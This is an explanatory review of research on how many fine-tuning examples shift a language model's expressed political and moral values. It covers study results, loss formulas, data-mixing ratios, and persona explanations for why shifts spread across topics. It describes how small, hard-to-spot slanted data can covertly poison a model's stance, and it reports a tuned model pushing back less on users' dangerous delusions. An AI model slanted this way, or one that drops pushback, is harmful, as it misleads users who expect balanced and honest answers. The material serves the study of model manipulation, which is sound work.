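# Data and compute needed to shift a language model's values by fine-tuning

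## What fine-tuning changes, and how a shift in values is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a comparatively small set of new examples. Companies use it to teach a general model their house style or knowledge of their industry. It can also change the opinions a model expresses. For example, a model that gives left-leaning answers about the economy can give right-leaning ones after training on about a thousand examples. Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats its users or judges moral questions. The number of examples and the amount of computing needed depend on the training method and on how the change is measured.

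### How a chat model comes about

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to give more probability to the token that really came next. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is poorly suited to opinion surveys. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice opinion questions. Each model picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and they did not treat these answers as values.

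Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train first on example conversations, then on judgments about which of two answers is better, and often after that on rewards for correct answers. Some release the model from each stage, so outsiders can see what each one changed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used these releases to measure how often a model sides with an opinion the user has just stated, where 50% would be neutral. For Tülu 3 8B, the rate rose from 84.8% after training on the example conversations to 92.0% after training on the judgments. For OLMo 3 7B, it rose only from 79.6% to 81.8%.

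Fine-tuning repeats this kind of training with somebody else's data, and usually far less of it. The raw material is a file of examples, each with a prompt and an answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, for instance, paired questions on subjects such as immigration with answers of under 100 words, written to lean left or right without naming a party. Training reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole answer, and the quantity to reduce is its negative logarithm, averaged over the examples:

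L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the example answer, and π_θ(y | x) the probability of that answer under the parameters θ. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. An update changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.036 and the loss about 3.3. The example answer is now more likely, and similar answers usually are too. Because the model uses the same parameters for every subject, its answers to quite different questions can also change.

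An epoch is one full pass through the training file. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its parameters), on 1,000 examples for three epochs, with 16 examples per update, or roughly 190 updates. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on at most 200 examples for four epochs, with one example per update, so their largest files produced 800 updates. The smaller file led to more updates, so the number of examples alone is a poor measure of how much a model was trained. Many projects also save memory by updating only a small add-on to the parameters, a technique called LoRA.

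### What the training methods take as input

The procedure just described is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Its input is a prompt and one answer to copy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self. How much more likely has the chosen answer become, relative to the copy? How much more likely has the rejected one become? Training widens the difference between the two. In the notation of Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, the loss is

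−E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

with y_w the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, π_ref the frozen copy, β a constant that scales the comparison, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Whatever the two answers have in common carries little information here. If both favour more immigration and differ only in politeness, the pair teaches politeness.

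Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model using prompts and a rule for scoring replies, without written answers. The model produces several replies to the same prompt (eight in the experiments of Liu and colleagues), the rule scores each, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. When nearly all the replies to an opinion question pick the same option, their scores hardly differ and the model has little to learn from.

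So an "example" means something different under each method. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used one set of reply pairs, built from survey answers, for both SFT and DPO. SFT used only the chosen replies, while DPO also used the rejected ones, so 500 DPO examples contain 1,000 answers. GRPO examples are prompts without answers, but GRPO also needs a scoring rule that can tell a conservative reply from a liberal one.

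### Reading values from answers

Bhatia and colleagues describe a model's values as the latent positions behind its answers, and its stance as the explicit position it takes in a given answer. Only the stance can be observed. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a stance, but a question about the current immigration rate does not. The term "expressed values" refers to the stances, preferences and moral verdicts that appear in a model's answers, whether or not the model holds them inwardly.

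The most familiar instrument is the political orientation quiz, which places a person on a map of left and right. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 of these quizzes to 24 chat models, ten times each. Rozado asked each question separately, listing the allowed answers and varying the surrounding wording at random. A second model then matched each reply to one of the allowed answers, and in a sample of 119 it agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time. Replies often fitted no allowed answer, in which case Rozado's script asked again, up to ten times. GPT-4 gave such replies 33% of the time, mostly by disclaiming any political preferences. The results therefore show what a model answers when pressed, and they also depend on the quiz. Most of the 11 put the chat models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist.

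Surveys, unlike quizzes, let researchers compare a model's answers with people's. The usual source is OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled in 2023 from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It records how 60 groups, including Democrats and Republicans, answered each question. Graham and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each option with the distribution of each party's answers, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, a Democratic lean of 0.047.

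Liu and colleagues used a cruder measure. They kept the 200 questions on which the majorities of the two parties disagree, counted how often the model gave each majority's answer, and divided the Democratic count by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the model agreed equally often with both. They note that the parties' full distributions of answers are often similar on these questions, so the method can exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

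The measured shift also depends on which questions are asked. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) ranks OpinionQA questions by the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two parties' answer shares. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a yes-or-no question, the gap is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The study tests its models on the 160 questions with the widest gaps in a held-out set. This is a sensible way to detect a partisan change, but the shift on those questions should look larger than the shift over the whole survey.

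A forced-choice test is simpler still, because nobody has to interpret the answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 questions, each with one left-coded and one right-coded option, and had the model answer with a single letter, which a program counted. The results can differ a great deal from those of other tests. After Google's Gemma-3 12B was trained on right-leaning economics answers, its open-ended answers moved right by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its share of left-coded picks in the forced choice fell by 0.179, more than four times as much. After left-leaning training, the two figures were close, at 0.087 and 0.069, so no fixed rate could convert one test's results into the other's in both cases. One plausible reason for the gap is that a forced choice leaves no room to hedge, so a small tilt can change the model's pick.

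Open-ended answers come closest to ordinary use, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a small part of it. Researchers nearly always score open-ended answers with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers to 550 questions as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with 92% of the labels. OpenAI's own test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Its judge checks for five faults, including one-sided coverage and political opinions that the model presents as its own, and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that swung from left to right could keep the same score. This limits the test's use for tracking a deliberate shift.

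Revealed preference, a term from economics, means inferring what someone values from their choices instead of their statements. Bhatia and colleagues place their reading of stances in this tradition. To apply it to a persona, one would offer the model two traits, such as bluntness and tact, ask it to reply in whichever it prefers, and have a judge identify which trait the reply shows. Many such comparisons yield a ranking of traits, which one can compare before and after training.

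Each of these instruments has its critics, and some of the doubts go to whether the answers reflect anything stable in the model.

### The bias score and the shift

Several studies of political stance use one simple number, which Chen and colleagues set out. A judge labels each answer left, neutral or right. Left counts as −1, neutral as 0 and right as +1, and the score is the average:

S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

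The score runs from −1, where every answer leans left, to +1, where every answer leans right. A model whose answers are 60% left-leaning, 30% neutral and 10% right-leaning scores 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.5.

A score of 0 can mean either that a model is neutral on every question or that it splits evenly between hard left and hard right. The prompt also affects the score. Chen and colleagues asked their models for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which probably pushes scores away from zero even though neutral was one of the permitted leanings.

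Studies that report a score between −1 and 1 do not all define it the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows Chen's scheme but lets the judge choose only between left and right. In the example above, the judge would have to label the 30% of neutral answers left or right, so the same model could score anything from −0.8 to −0.2. Graham and colleagues use a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so their signs are reversed and their range is half as wide. A move of −0.19 on their scale corresponds very roughly to +0.38 on Chen's.

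A shift is the score after training minus the score before:

shift = S(after) − S(before)

On Chen's scale, the shift can range from −2 to +2. If the model that scored −0.5 gives 20% left-leaning, 30% neutral and 50% right-leaning answers after training, its new score is +0.3 and the shift is +0.8. The starting score limits how far a model can shift in each direction. A model at −0.9 can move left by only 0.1 but right by as much as 1.9. The unmodified chat models that Chen and colleagues tested mostly leaned left, so large rightward shifts were easier to obtain than large leftward ones.

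A careful experiment also includes a control run on neutral data, because subtracting the old score does not isolate the effect of the slant in the data. GPT-4.1 still moved somewhat to the right when Graham and colleagues trained it on deliberately balanced economics answers. Llama-2-7B moved left when Chen and colleagues trained it on Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset with no political aim.

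### Examples, computing and the size of the shift

Three quantities describe a value fine-tune: the number of examples, the amount of compute and the size of the shift. Compute grows with the number of tokens in the examples, the number of epochs and the size of the model. The number of examples needed depends on how large the intended shift is and which subjects it covers.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100 left-leaning examples about gender and sexuality, and its score on immigration went from near neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning examples on the same subject hardly moved that score, with the same model and the same test, so the number of examples needed can depend on the direction of the intended shift.

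The breadth of a shift in values matters as much as its size. Liu and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half their party questions, then tested them on both halves. They measured the average distance from equal agreement with the two parties, which can be at most 50 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 35.5 points on the half covered by training and 18.8 on the other half. Teaching a model set answers to a known list of questions is a much smaller change than giving it a consistent outlook on unlisted questions.

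Graham and colleagues define breadth as the range of subjects on which the shift is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they mixed 200 slanted economics examples with 200 neutral ones, the left-leaning examples still shifted GPT-4.1 on all ten untrained subject areas tested, and the right-leaning examples shifted it on two. Whether 200 right-leaning examples were enough in that run depends on how broad a shift one wanted.

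## How many examples move a political stance

Researchers have shifted a model's political stance with as few as 16 examples and with more than 30,000. Most reported success with only one number of examples, so their results don't show whether a tenth as many would have been enough. The results from 2023 and 2024 are for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and older models that developers have since replaced, but they are still useful here because one of these early experiments varied the number of examples and measured the shift each time.

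### RightWingGPT, 2023 and 2024

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and 14 placed it left of centre. Rozado then fine-tuned Davinci, a closely related OpenAI model, to give right-leaning answers. The Marginal Revolution blog post *RightWingGPT* quotes the aim as a mix of social conservatism, free markets, military strength and patriotism that would be roughly the mirror image of ChatGPT's views.

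The training data began as 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and a few hundred longer answers, partly inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. The 2023 brief gives the number of longer answers as 224, but Rozado's original announcement, as quoted in the web post *The Crazy Years*, gives 489. The total was therefore between about 580 and 840 distinct examples. Another OpenAI model rephrased these to produce 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers, or roughly six to nine wordings of each example on average. Trials, training and testing together cost less than $300 in computing.

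RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on quizzes outside its training data, but Rozado compared it with ChatGPT, not with Davinci before fine-tuning. In the 2024 study, untuned models of the GPT-3 family scored close to the centre and gave many incoherent answers. RightWingGPT may therefore have moved less than its distance from ChatGPT suggests.

In that 2024 study Rozado repeated the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo with much more text. The right-leaning model trained on 31,848 snippets (6.8 million tokens) from books, model-written answers to political questions, and magazines such as *National Review*. A left-leaning model trained on 34,434 snippets (7.6 million tokens) from sources such as *The New Yorker*. A third model, meant to be moderate, trained on 14,293 longer snippets (17.1 million tokens). Each run made two passes through its data. *How Chatbots became Political*, a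 university course page, puts the total training cost of the left and right models at about $2,000.

Before any such training, the 24 chat models that Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass quiz and −4.19 on its social axis. Both axes run from −10 to +10, and negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. After training, the right-leaning model scored in the right-leaning region of all four two-axis quizzes, the left-leaning model moved left, and the moderate one ended up closer to the middle. The other seven quizzes gave similar results. Rozado published these positions as points on charts, so the direction of each shift is clear but its size is harder to judge.

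The 2024 right-leaning set was six times as large as the 2023 one, and each produced a right-leaning model. Neither project tested whether the extra 26,000 snippets had any effect.

### A thousand examples on one topic

Chen and colleagues built their training data, IdeoINST, so that they could control its political slant. It covers six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They took seed questions on each topic from OpinionQA, a set of Pew survey questions, with the number ranging from 37 for immigration to 165 for gender. They then showed GPT-4 five questions at a time and had it write 20 new ones. A filter removed any question whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool. When every topic had at least 1,000 questions, GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The finished dataset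 has about 6,000 questions and 12,000 answers.

Each training run used one topic and one leaning. Before a run on gender, for example, the researchers removed questions that also touched on any of the other five topics, so that a shift on immigration could not come from examples about immigration. Each run therefore probably used slightly fewer than the usual figure of 1,000 examples.

The shifts were large. The scores below come from the shares of left, neutral and right answers that Chen and colleagues published for most of the trained models, and they run from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). Training on 1,000 right-leaning examples about gender moved Llama-2-7B from −0.66 to +0.59 on the economy and from −0.83 to +0.33 on race. The same examples moved GPT-3.5 from −0.78 to +0.75 on the economy. On immigration, they moved GPT-3.5 from −0.29 to +0.80 but Llama-2-7B only from −0.02 to +0.22,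 so the same data can have very different effects on different models.

Chen and colleagues concluded from four models that larger ones shift more easily, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size because the models also differ in age, training data and developer. GPT-3.5 shifted the most, and GPT-2-XL, the smallest at 1.6 billion parameters, generally shifted the least. However, Llama-2-13B shifted less than Llama-2-7B, which they attributed to the 13B model's stronger initial left lean.

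### From 100 examples to 1,000

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or all 1,000 of the gender examples and measured how far its stance shifted on the economy, immigration and race. The results therefore show how the number of examples affects the spread of a stance to subjects the examples do not mention. They did not run the same comparison on gender itself.

Training on 100 left-leaning examples brought the scores on the economy and race close to −1, and using 500 moved them very little further. Training on 100 right-leaning examples moved the same two scores well to the right, and larger sets moved them further by smaller and smaller amounts. If every run used the same settings (three passes over the data, 16 examples per update), training on 100 examples took about 21 updates.

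The curve flattens partly because the score has a limit, and Llama-2-7B could move only 0.34 further on the economy and 0.17 on race before reaching it. The score also doesn't measure how extreme an answer is, so once the judge model labels an answer "left", a more radical version of it doesn't change the score.

The training signal also weakens, because answers that are already probable under the model produce smaller corrections. If a model already gives left-leaning answers, another left-leaning example does little to change its politics and mostly teaches it wording.

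Finally, a fully trained model should be about as slanted as its training file, because the loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same mix as the examples. Results from Chen and colleagues fit this closely. GPT-4 rated their right-leaning gender answers as 43% right, 49% neutral and 8% left, which gives the file a score of +0.35. After training on it, Llama-2-7B scored +0.34 on gender. On race, the file scored +0.50 and the trained model +0.51. On crime and guns, the file and the model both scored +0.86. The test questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so memorization may explain part of the match. Even so, more examples of the same kind would probably not have moved these scores, though a more strongly slanted file might have.

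### Why immigration moved left and not right

Llama-2-7B's score on immigration reached −0.7 after fine-tuning on 100 left-leaning examples, most of the way to the −0.82 it reached with 1,000. Fine-tuning on 100 right-leaning examples barely changed the score.

GPT-4 rated 98% of the left-leaning gender examples as left, but only 43% of the right-leaning ones as right and about 8% as left. A hundred right-leaning examples therefore included far fewer that leaned the intended way than a hundred left-leaning ones did. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same hundred right-leaning examples shifted the economy and race scores a good deal.

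The starting point was also less neutral than it looks. Before training, 50% of Llama-2-7B's immigration answers leaned left, 48% leaned right and only 2% were neutral. Left-leaning training converted most of the right-leaning answers. After 1,000 right-leaning examples, the right-leaning share was 47%, the left-leaning share had fallen to 25% and the neutral share had risen to 28%. The score moved to +0.22 only because the model gave fewer left-leaning answers. The model seems to have learned the mildness of its examples as well as their direction.

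Training on the subject itself worked much better. With 1,000 right-leaning examples about immigration, the immigration score reached about +0.88. To shift a model's stance on one issue, it makes sense to write examples about that issue.

### Slanted examples in a neutral file

Real training files rarely contain only slanted examples, so Chen and colleagues mixed their 1,000 gender examples into the Alpaca instruction data. One run used all 52,000 Alpaca examples, a ratio of about 1:50, and another used 10,000, a ratio of 1:10. The model still shifted substantially at 1:50, when only about 2% of the examples were slanted.

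Slanted examples that make up only 2 percent of the training data are easy to miss when checking by sampling, since a random sample of 50 would contain about one. But both mixtures contained 1,000 slanted examples and differed only in the amount of neutral material. Two percent of a 1,000-example file is 20 examples, and the experiment did not test whether 20 would be enough.

### A different quiz and a different judge

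Because GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and labelled the results, the trained models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the models the 62 human-written questions of the Political Compass and had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers.

GPT-3.5 passed this check. Right-leaning training moved it by between +0.63 and +0.89, depending on the training topic, and left-leaning training by between −0.35 and −0.65. Llama-2-7B moved left by similar amounts, from −0.52 to −0.71, but moved right by only +0.03 to +0.34. The model that moved by +0.03 was trained on right-leaning answers about race, and it had moved by +1.34 on the IdeoINST questions about the economy.

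This weakens the study's best-known finding. The sweep from 100 to 1,000 examples used only Llama-2-7B, and that model's rightward shift mostly disappeared when the questions and the judge changed. The leftward shift remained, although the model already leaned left on several subjects before fine-tuning.

### Two to three dozen examples

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*. They were developing an instrument for measuring political bias and needed one clearly liberal and one clearly conservative version of each model to calibrate it. They based their training examples on the 12 items of the Social and Economic Conservatism Scale, a psychological questionnaire, and each example paired a question with an answer of one or two sentences. They report using "two to three dozen instruction pairs". The files for Llama 3.2 1B, a small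 open-weight model, held 16 left-leaning and 33 right-leaning pairs.

The Llama runs used few examples but made 20 passes over them, with up to 10 examples per update. This gives about 40 updates for the 16 pairs and 80 for the 33. Even the smaller run had roughly twice as many updates as 100 examples would give at the settings Chen and colleagues used.

The researchers then presented 105 political statements to each model, 105 times each. A separate model graded each reply on a four-point scale of agreement or disagreement, or marked it "prefer not to answer". Fine-tuning mainly made the models answer more often. Untuned GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% after left-leaning training and 1.66% after right-leaning training. For the small Llama, avoidance fell from 55.02% to 3.54% and 12.56%, respectively. Among answers that took a position, the left-tuned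 and right-tuned versions of each model fell on opposite sides of the untuned version.

Wachter and colleagues call this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence about the size of a shift in stance. They used one training file per model and leaning, so the results do not show how the shift varies with the number of examples. They also had no control model trained on a few dozen short, direct, non-political answers. Such training might have reduced avoidance just as well. The test statements draw on the same psychological framework as the training examples, so the results do not show whether the stance spreads to other subjects. The left-right scale was fitted to the answers of the same six models that were then placed on it, which makes a clear separation likely.

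The study does support the claim that a few dozen examples can end a model's reluctance to take political positions. Chen and colleagues could not have seen this effect clearly, because their prompt asked for a response with a distinct political leaning.

### Aiming at a position between left and right

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to place models at five political positions, a finer goal than pushing them left or right: progressive-left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative-right. They collected statements by 447 American politicians from the website OnTheIssues and sorted the politicians into the five groups using records of which members of Congress sponsor one another's bills. GPT-4o turned the statements into questions and first-person answers, producing between 2,093 (centre) and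 6,843 (progressive-left) pairs for each group. Several thousand more entries came from other tasks, such as filling gaps in party manifestos and ranking statements.

They fine-tuned three open-weight models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, in two stages, first towards a broad political camp and then towards a specific position. For comparison, they gave the untuned models a prompt that named the position to adopt.

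Fine-tuning separated distant political positions well. On the Political Compass, the average gap between the progressive-left and centre models was 2.44 points with prompting alone and 7.38 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not reliably separate neighbouring positions. The economic gap between the progressive-left and left-wing models grew only from 0.74 to about 1.03, and the one between the right-wing and conservative-right models reached 1.88, but neither difference was statistically significant.

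In another test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers computed an ideology score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), as they had for real politicians. Llama-3's fine-tuned progressive-left and left-wing versions scored nearly the same, at 0.263 and 0.277, while the untuned model had scored 0.111 and 0.222 with prompting alone. For the other two models, the gap between these two stances was somewhat larger after fine-tuning than before.

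It is hard to say whether more examples would have helped, because Paschalides and colleagues did not vary the number, and because progressive-left and left-wing politicians want many of the same things, so their statements overlap. The result does suggest that moving a model to one side of the political spectrum takes a very different number of examples than moving it to a particular point.

### Newer models, and examples without training

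Few-shot prompting instead supplies examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *Political Plasticity* (2026) tested one to nine examples on several models, including two GPT-5 models, and found that the shift grew steadily with the number of examples. Both GPT-5 models and the small Gemma 2 2B shifted on both axes measured, while the other models shifted mainly on economic freedom.

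Examples placed in the prompt can also change a model's answers, although the effect ends with the conversation. On economics, the subject of the fine-tuning data, Graham and colleagues found that five examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1 by 0.21 to the right or 0.17 to the left, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for fine-tuning. The model evidently needed no fine-tuning to produce most of that shift, because it already had right-leaning and left-leaning answers available and a few examples were enough to indicate which to give. This bears on the steep start of the curve that Chen and colleagues found, since it shows that a model can change its answers after seeing a handful of cases.

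### The counts side by side

The table lists the fine-tuning results. Rows marked "historical" predate 2025. The last column matters as much as the third, because a change in avoidance, a change in a −1 to +1 score and a new place on a quiz are different kinds of results.

| Study | Year | Model | Examples | Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | 2023, historical | Davinci | 5,282 pairs, from several hundred originals | Right of centre | Quizzes outside the training data |
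| Rozado | 2024, historical | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31,848 right-leaning snippets | Moved to the right-leaning region | 11 quizzes |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024, historical | Llama-2-7B | 100 left-leaning, on gender | Immigration: about 0 to about −0.7 | GPT-4 labels, −1 to +1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024, historical | Llama-2-7B | 100 right-leaning, on gender | Immigration: almost no change | GPT-4 labels, −1 to +1 |
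| Chen and colleagues | 2024, historical | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 right-leaning, on gender | Immigration: −0.02 to +0.22 | GPT-4 labels, −1 to +1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024, historical | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 right-leaning, on gender | Immigration: −0.29 to +0.80 | GPT-4 labels, −1 to +1 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B | 16 left-leaning or 33 right-leaning | Avoidance: 55% to 4% or 13% | Replies to 105 statements |
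| Paschalides and colleagues | 2025 | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama-3-8B | 2,093 to 6,843 pairs per position, plus other tasks | Distant positions separate, neighbours often do not | Quizzes and votes on bills |
| Graham and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4.1 | At most 200, on economics | 0.26 to the right or 0.24 to the left | Open-ended answers, 0 to 1 |

### How far "a few hundred" can be stretched

Most of these projects used a language model to write or rewrite their data. Chen and colleagues trained only on answers written by GPT-4, which was instructed to make the political leaning clear. A hundred such short answers probably carry more political signal than a hundred passages from speeches or magazines, where much of the text is about something else. A party or church that wanted to train on its own documents might need many more examples, or might first need a model to condense the documents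 into questions and answers. None of these studies compares the two kinds of data using equal numbers of examples.

The politics in these studies is also almost entirely American. Text about Democrats and Republicans is abundant online, so a model has probably seen each side's views on most subjects many times before fine-tuning. For a movement that the pretraining text hardly mentions, the fine-tuning examples would have to teach the movement's views as well as shift the model toward them. Both Chen and colleagues and Paschalides and colleagues warn against applying their results to other countries, where an American progressive may count as a centrist.

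GPT-4 labelled the answers, and three human annotators agreed with its labels at a kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That is good for political text, but the agreement was concentrated on clearly left and clearly right answers and was poor on neutral ones. This affects the rightward results most, because GPT-4 labelled nearly half of the right-leaning gender answers neutral, and a different reader might have called many of them conservative.

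A few hundred model-written examples are enough to change which side a model takes on familiar American issues, at least when the prompt asks it to take one. For a leftward shift in Llama-2-7B, the number needed may be well under 100, since the sweep included no sizes between 0 and 100. For a rightward shift in the same model, the results depended heavily on the quiz even with 1,000 examples.

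## Why narrow training data shifts views on other topics

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on examples about gender, its answers on immigration, the economy and race also changed. A common explanation is that fine-tuning changes the kind of writer the model imitates. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, and a writer's views on gender help predict their views on immigration. Fine-tuning on one kind of writer's views on gender therefore makes the model more likely to imitate that kind of writer on every subject.

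### Inferring a speaker from the examples

A simple formula makes the idea more exact. Treat the model's answer to a question as a mixture of the answers that different speakers would give:

p(answer | question) = Σ_s p(s) × p(answer | question, s)

Here s is a speaker, p(s) is that speaker's weight in the mixture, and the last term is the probability that the speaker would give this answer. Fine-tuning has to make the example answers more probable, which it can do by changing what the speakers say, one subject at a time, or by moving weight to the speakers who already give answers like the examples.

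Shifting weight from one persona to another takes very little data. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that the model answers as its usual assistant rather than as a free-market economist, and the economist is 1.2 times as likely as the assistant to give each training answer. Twenty such answers multiply the economist's odds by 1.2 to the power of 20, or about 38, so the odds become roughly 4 to 1 in the economist's favour. Each answer is only weak evidence, and none mentions prisons or pollution, but the model would now answer most questions on those topics as the economist.

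These numbers are invented, and a real model has no list of speakers with weights attached. But the picture explains why a few dozen examples can be enough, since the economist's opinions are already in the model from pretraining and the examples only have to select them. Graham and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow one. That makes sense, because a narrow change must also encode where it applies.

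If the explanation is right, the writing style of the training data should matter as well as the opinions in it, since both help to identify a speaker. The shift should also be large on topics where that speaker would have characteristic views and small on topics where nobody does.

### Economics, music, food safety and workplace advice

Graham and colleagues tested the idea with training data that looks harmless. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a stronger model answer each in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, and the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated capital income is at the top. They paired another 100 questions about songs and artists with short answers from either a conservative country fan or a progressive fan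 of pop and hip-hop. They also built sets that a company might plausibly use, with 62 questions on business and finance and 50 on workplace policy. Keyword filters and manual checks kept each set to its subject.

After training GPT-4.1 on each file, they asked it questions in ten other categories, including criminal justice, health, education, history before 1900 and cultural taste. The original GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so negative numbers in the table are shifts to the right. The music rows are averages of the category results that Graham and colleagues published.

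| Training data | Examples | Mean shift over ten other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Music, conservative fan | 100 | −0.22 |
| Music, progressive fan | 100 | +0.15 |
| Business and finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Business and finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 |

The music result is the most surprising, because a hundred remarks about songs, each a sentence or two long, moved the model about as far as 200 paragraphs of economics. The workplace result is less surprising than its label suggests, because the answers are not politically neutral, and a reader would place the writer left of centre after a page or two. One answer advises against a five-day office rule because it burdens caregivers and disabled employees, and others treat individual complaints as signs of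 structural problems.

The shifts were largest on openly political subjects. Training on right-leaning economics answers shifted views on criminal justice by −0.32 and on cultural taste by −0.13. Views on everyday matters such as holidays and food also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. A general disturbance from fine-tuning would probably have changed those too. Training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 by about −0.05 on average, and subtracting that makes the rightward shift smaller (about −0.15) and the leftward shift larger (about +0.25).

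Tone had a large effect. The researchers rewrote the academic economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style and kept the content. The right-leaning set then shifted the other categories by about −0.13 instead of −0.20, averaged over the published category results. The difference was greater in a test with eight open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", each asked 20 times. A judge model labelled 28% of the answers extreme after training on the academic version and 2% after training on the chatty one. The untuned model gave no extreme answers, and the left-leaning economics model gave about 1%. With only eight questions, the 28% is a loose estimate (95% interval 7% to 48%). Still, a gap between two versions of the same arguments is what one would expect if an unfamiliar voice makes the model more likely to write as a different speaker.

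Food safety provides a cleaner test of voice because the researchers held the facts constant. They answered 100 questions about storing and handling food in plain scientific terms, then again with the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine. A judge scored the trained models from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). Training on the scientific version changed the score for health answers by −0.06, while training on the wellness version changed it by +0.49 and the score for architecture answers by +0.55. The wellness model also challenged users less when they described dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 for pushback against 0.74 for the untuned model. Part of this is probably style alone, since the wellness model also moved by +0.27 on questions about hobbies and practical skills, where credulity is hardly relevant, but the drop in pushback is harder to explain by style.

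A third version of the food answers contained false claims about life force and the dangers of pasteurisation. Training on it moved health answers by +0.88 and lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics by 16 points. Every other model stayed within one point of GPT-4.1's original 94.6%, so a shift in outlook does not normally come with a loss of competence.

The speaker explanation fits some results better than a simple left-right scale does. The researchers trained one model on the opinions of a snobbish professor of classical music. It moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10), and its average shift was near zero. The mix makes sense for a speaker like this, who is not reliably conservative.

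One result is hard to explain as the model imitating a conservative or liberal speaker. The researchers asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The untuned model chose the right-hand or clockwise option 47% of the time, compared with about 54% for models tuned to the political right and about 41% for those tuned to the left. Conservatives have no plausible political reason to prefer stirring clockwise, so some of the shift must come from associations between words. The effect is small, however, and did not extend to east and west.

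### How much the result depends on the test

GPT-4.1 was both the model tested and the judge of its fine-tuned versions, which is an obvious weakness. Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with two tests that need no judge, and the estimates of how far the model's views had shifted were very different.

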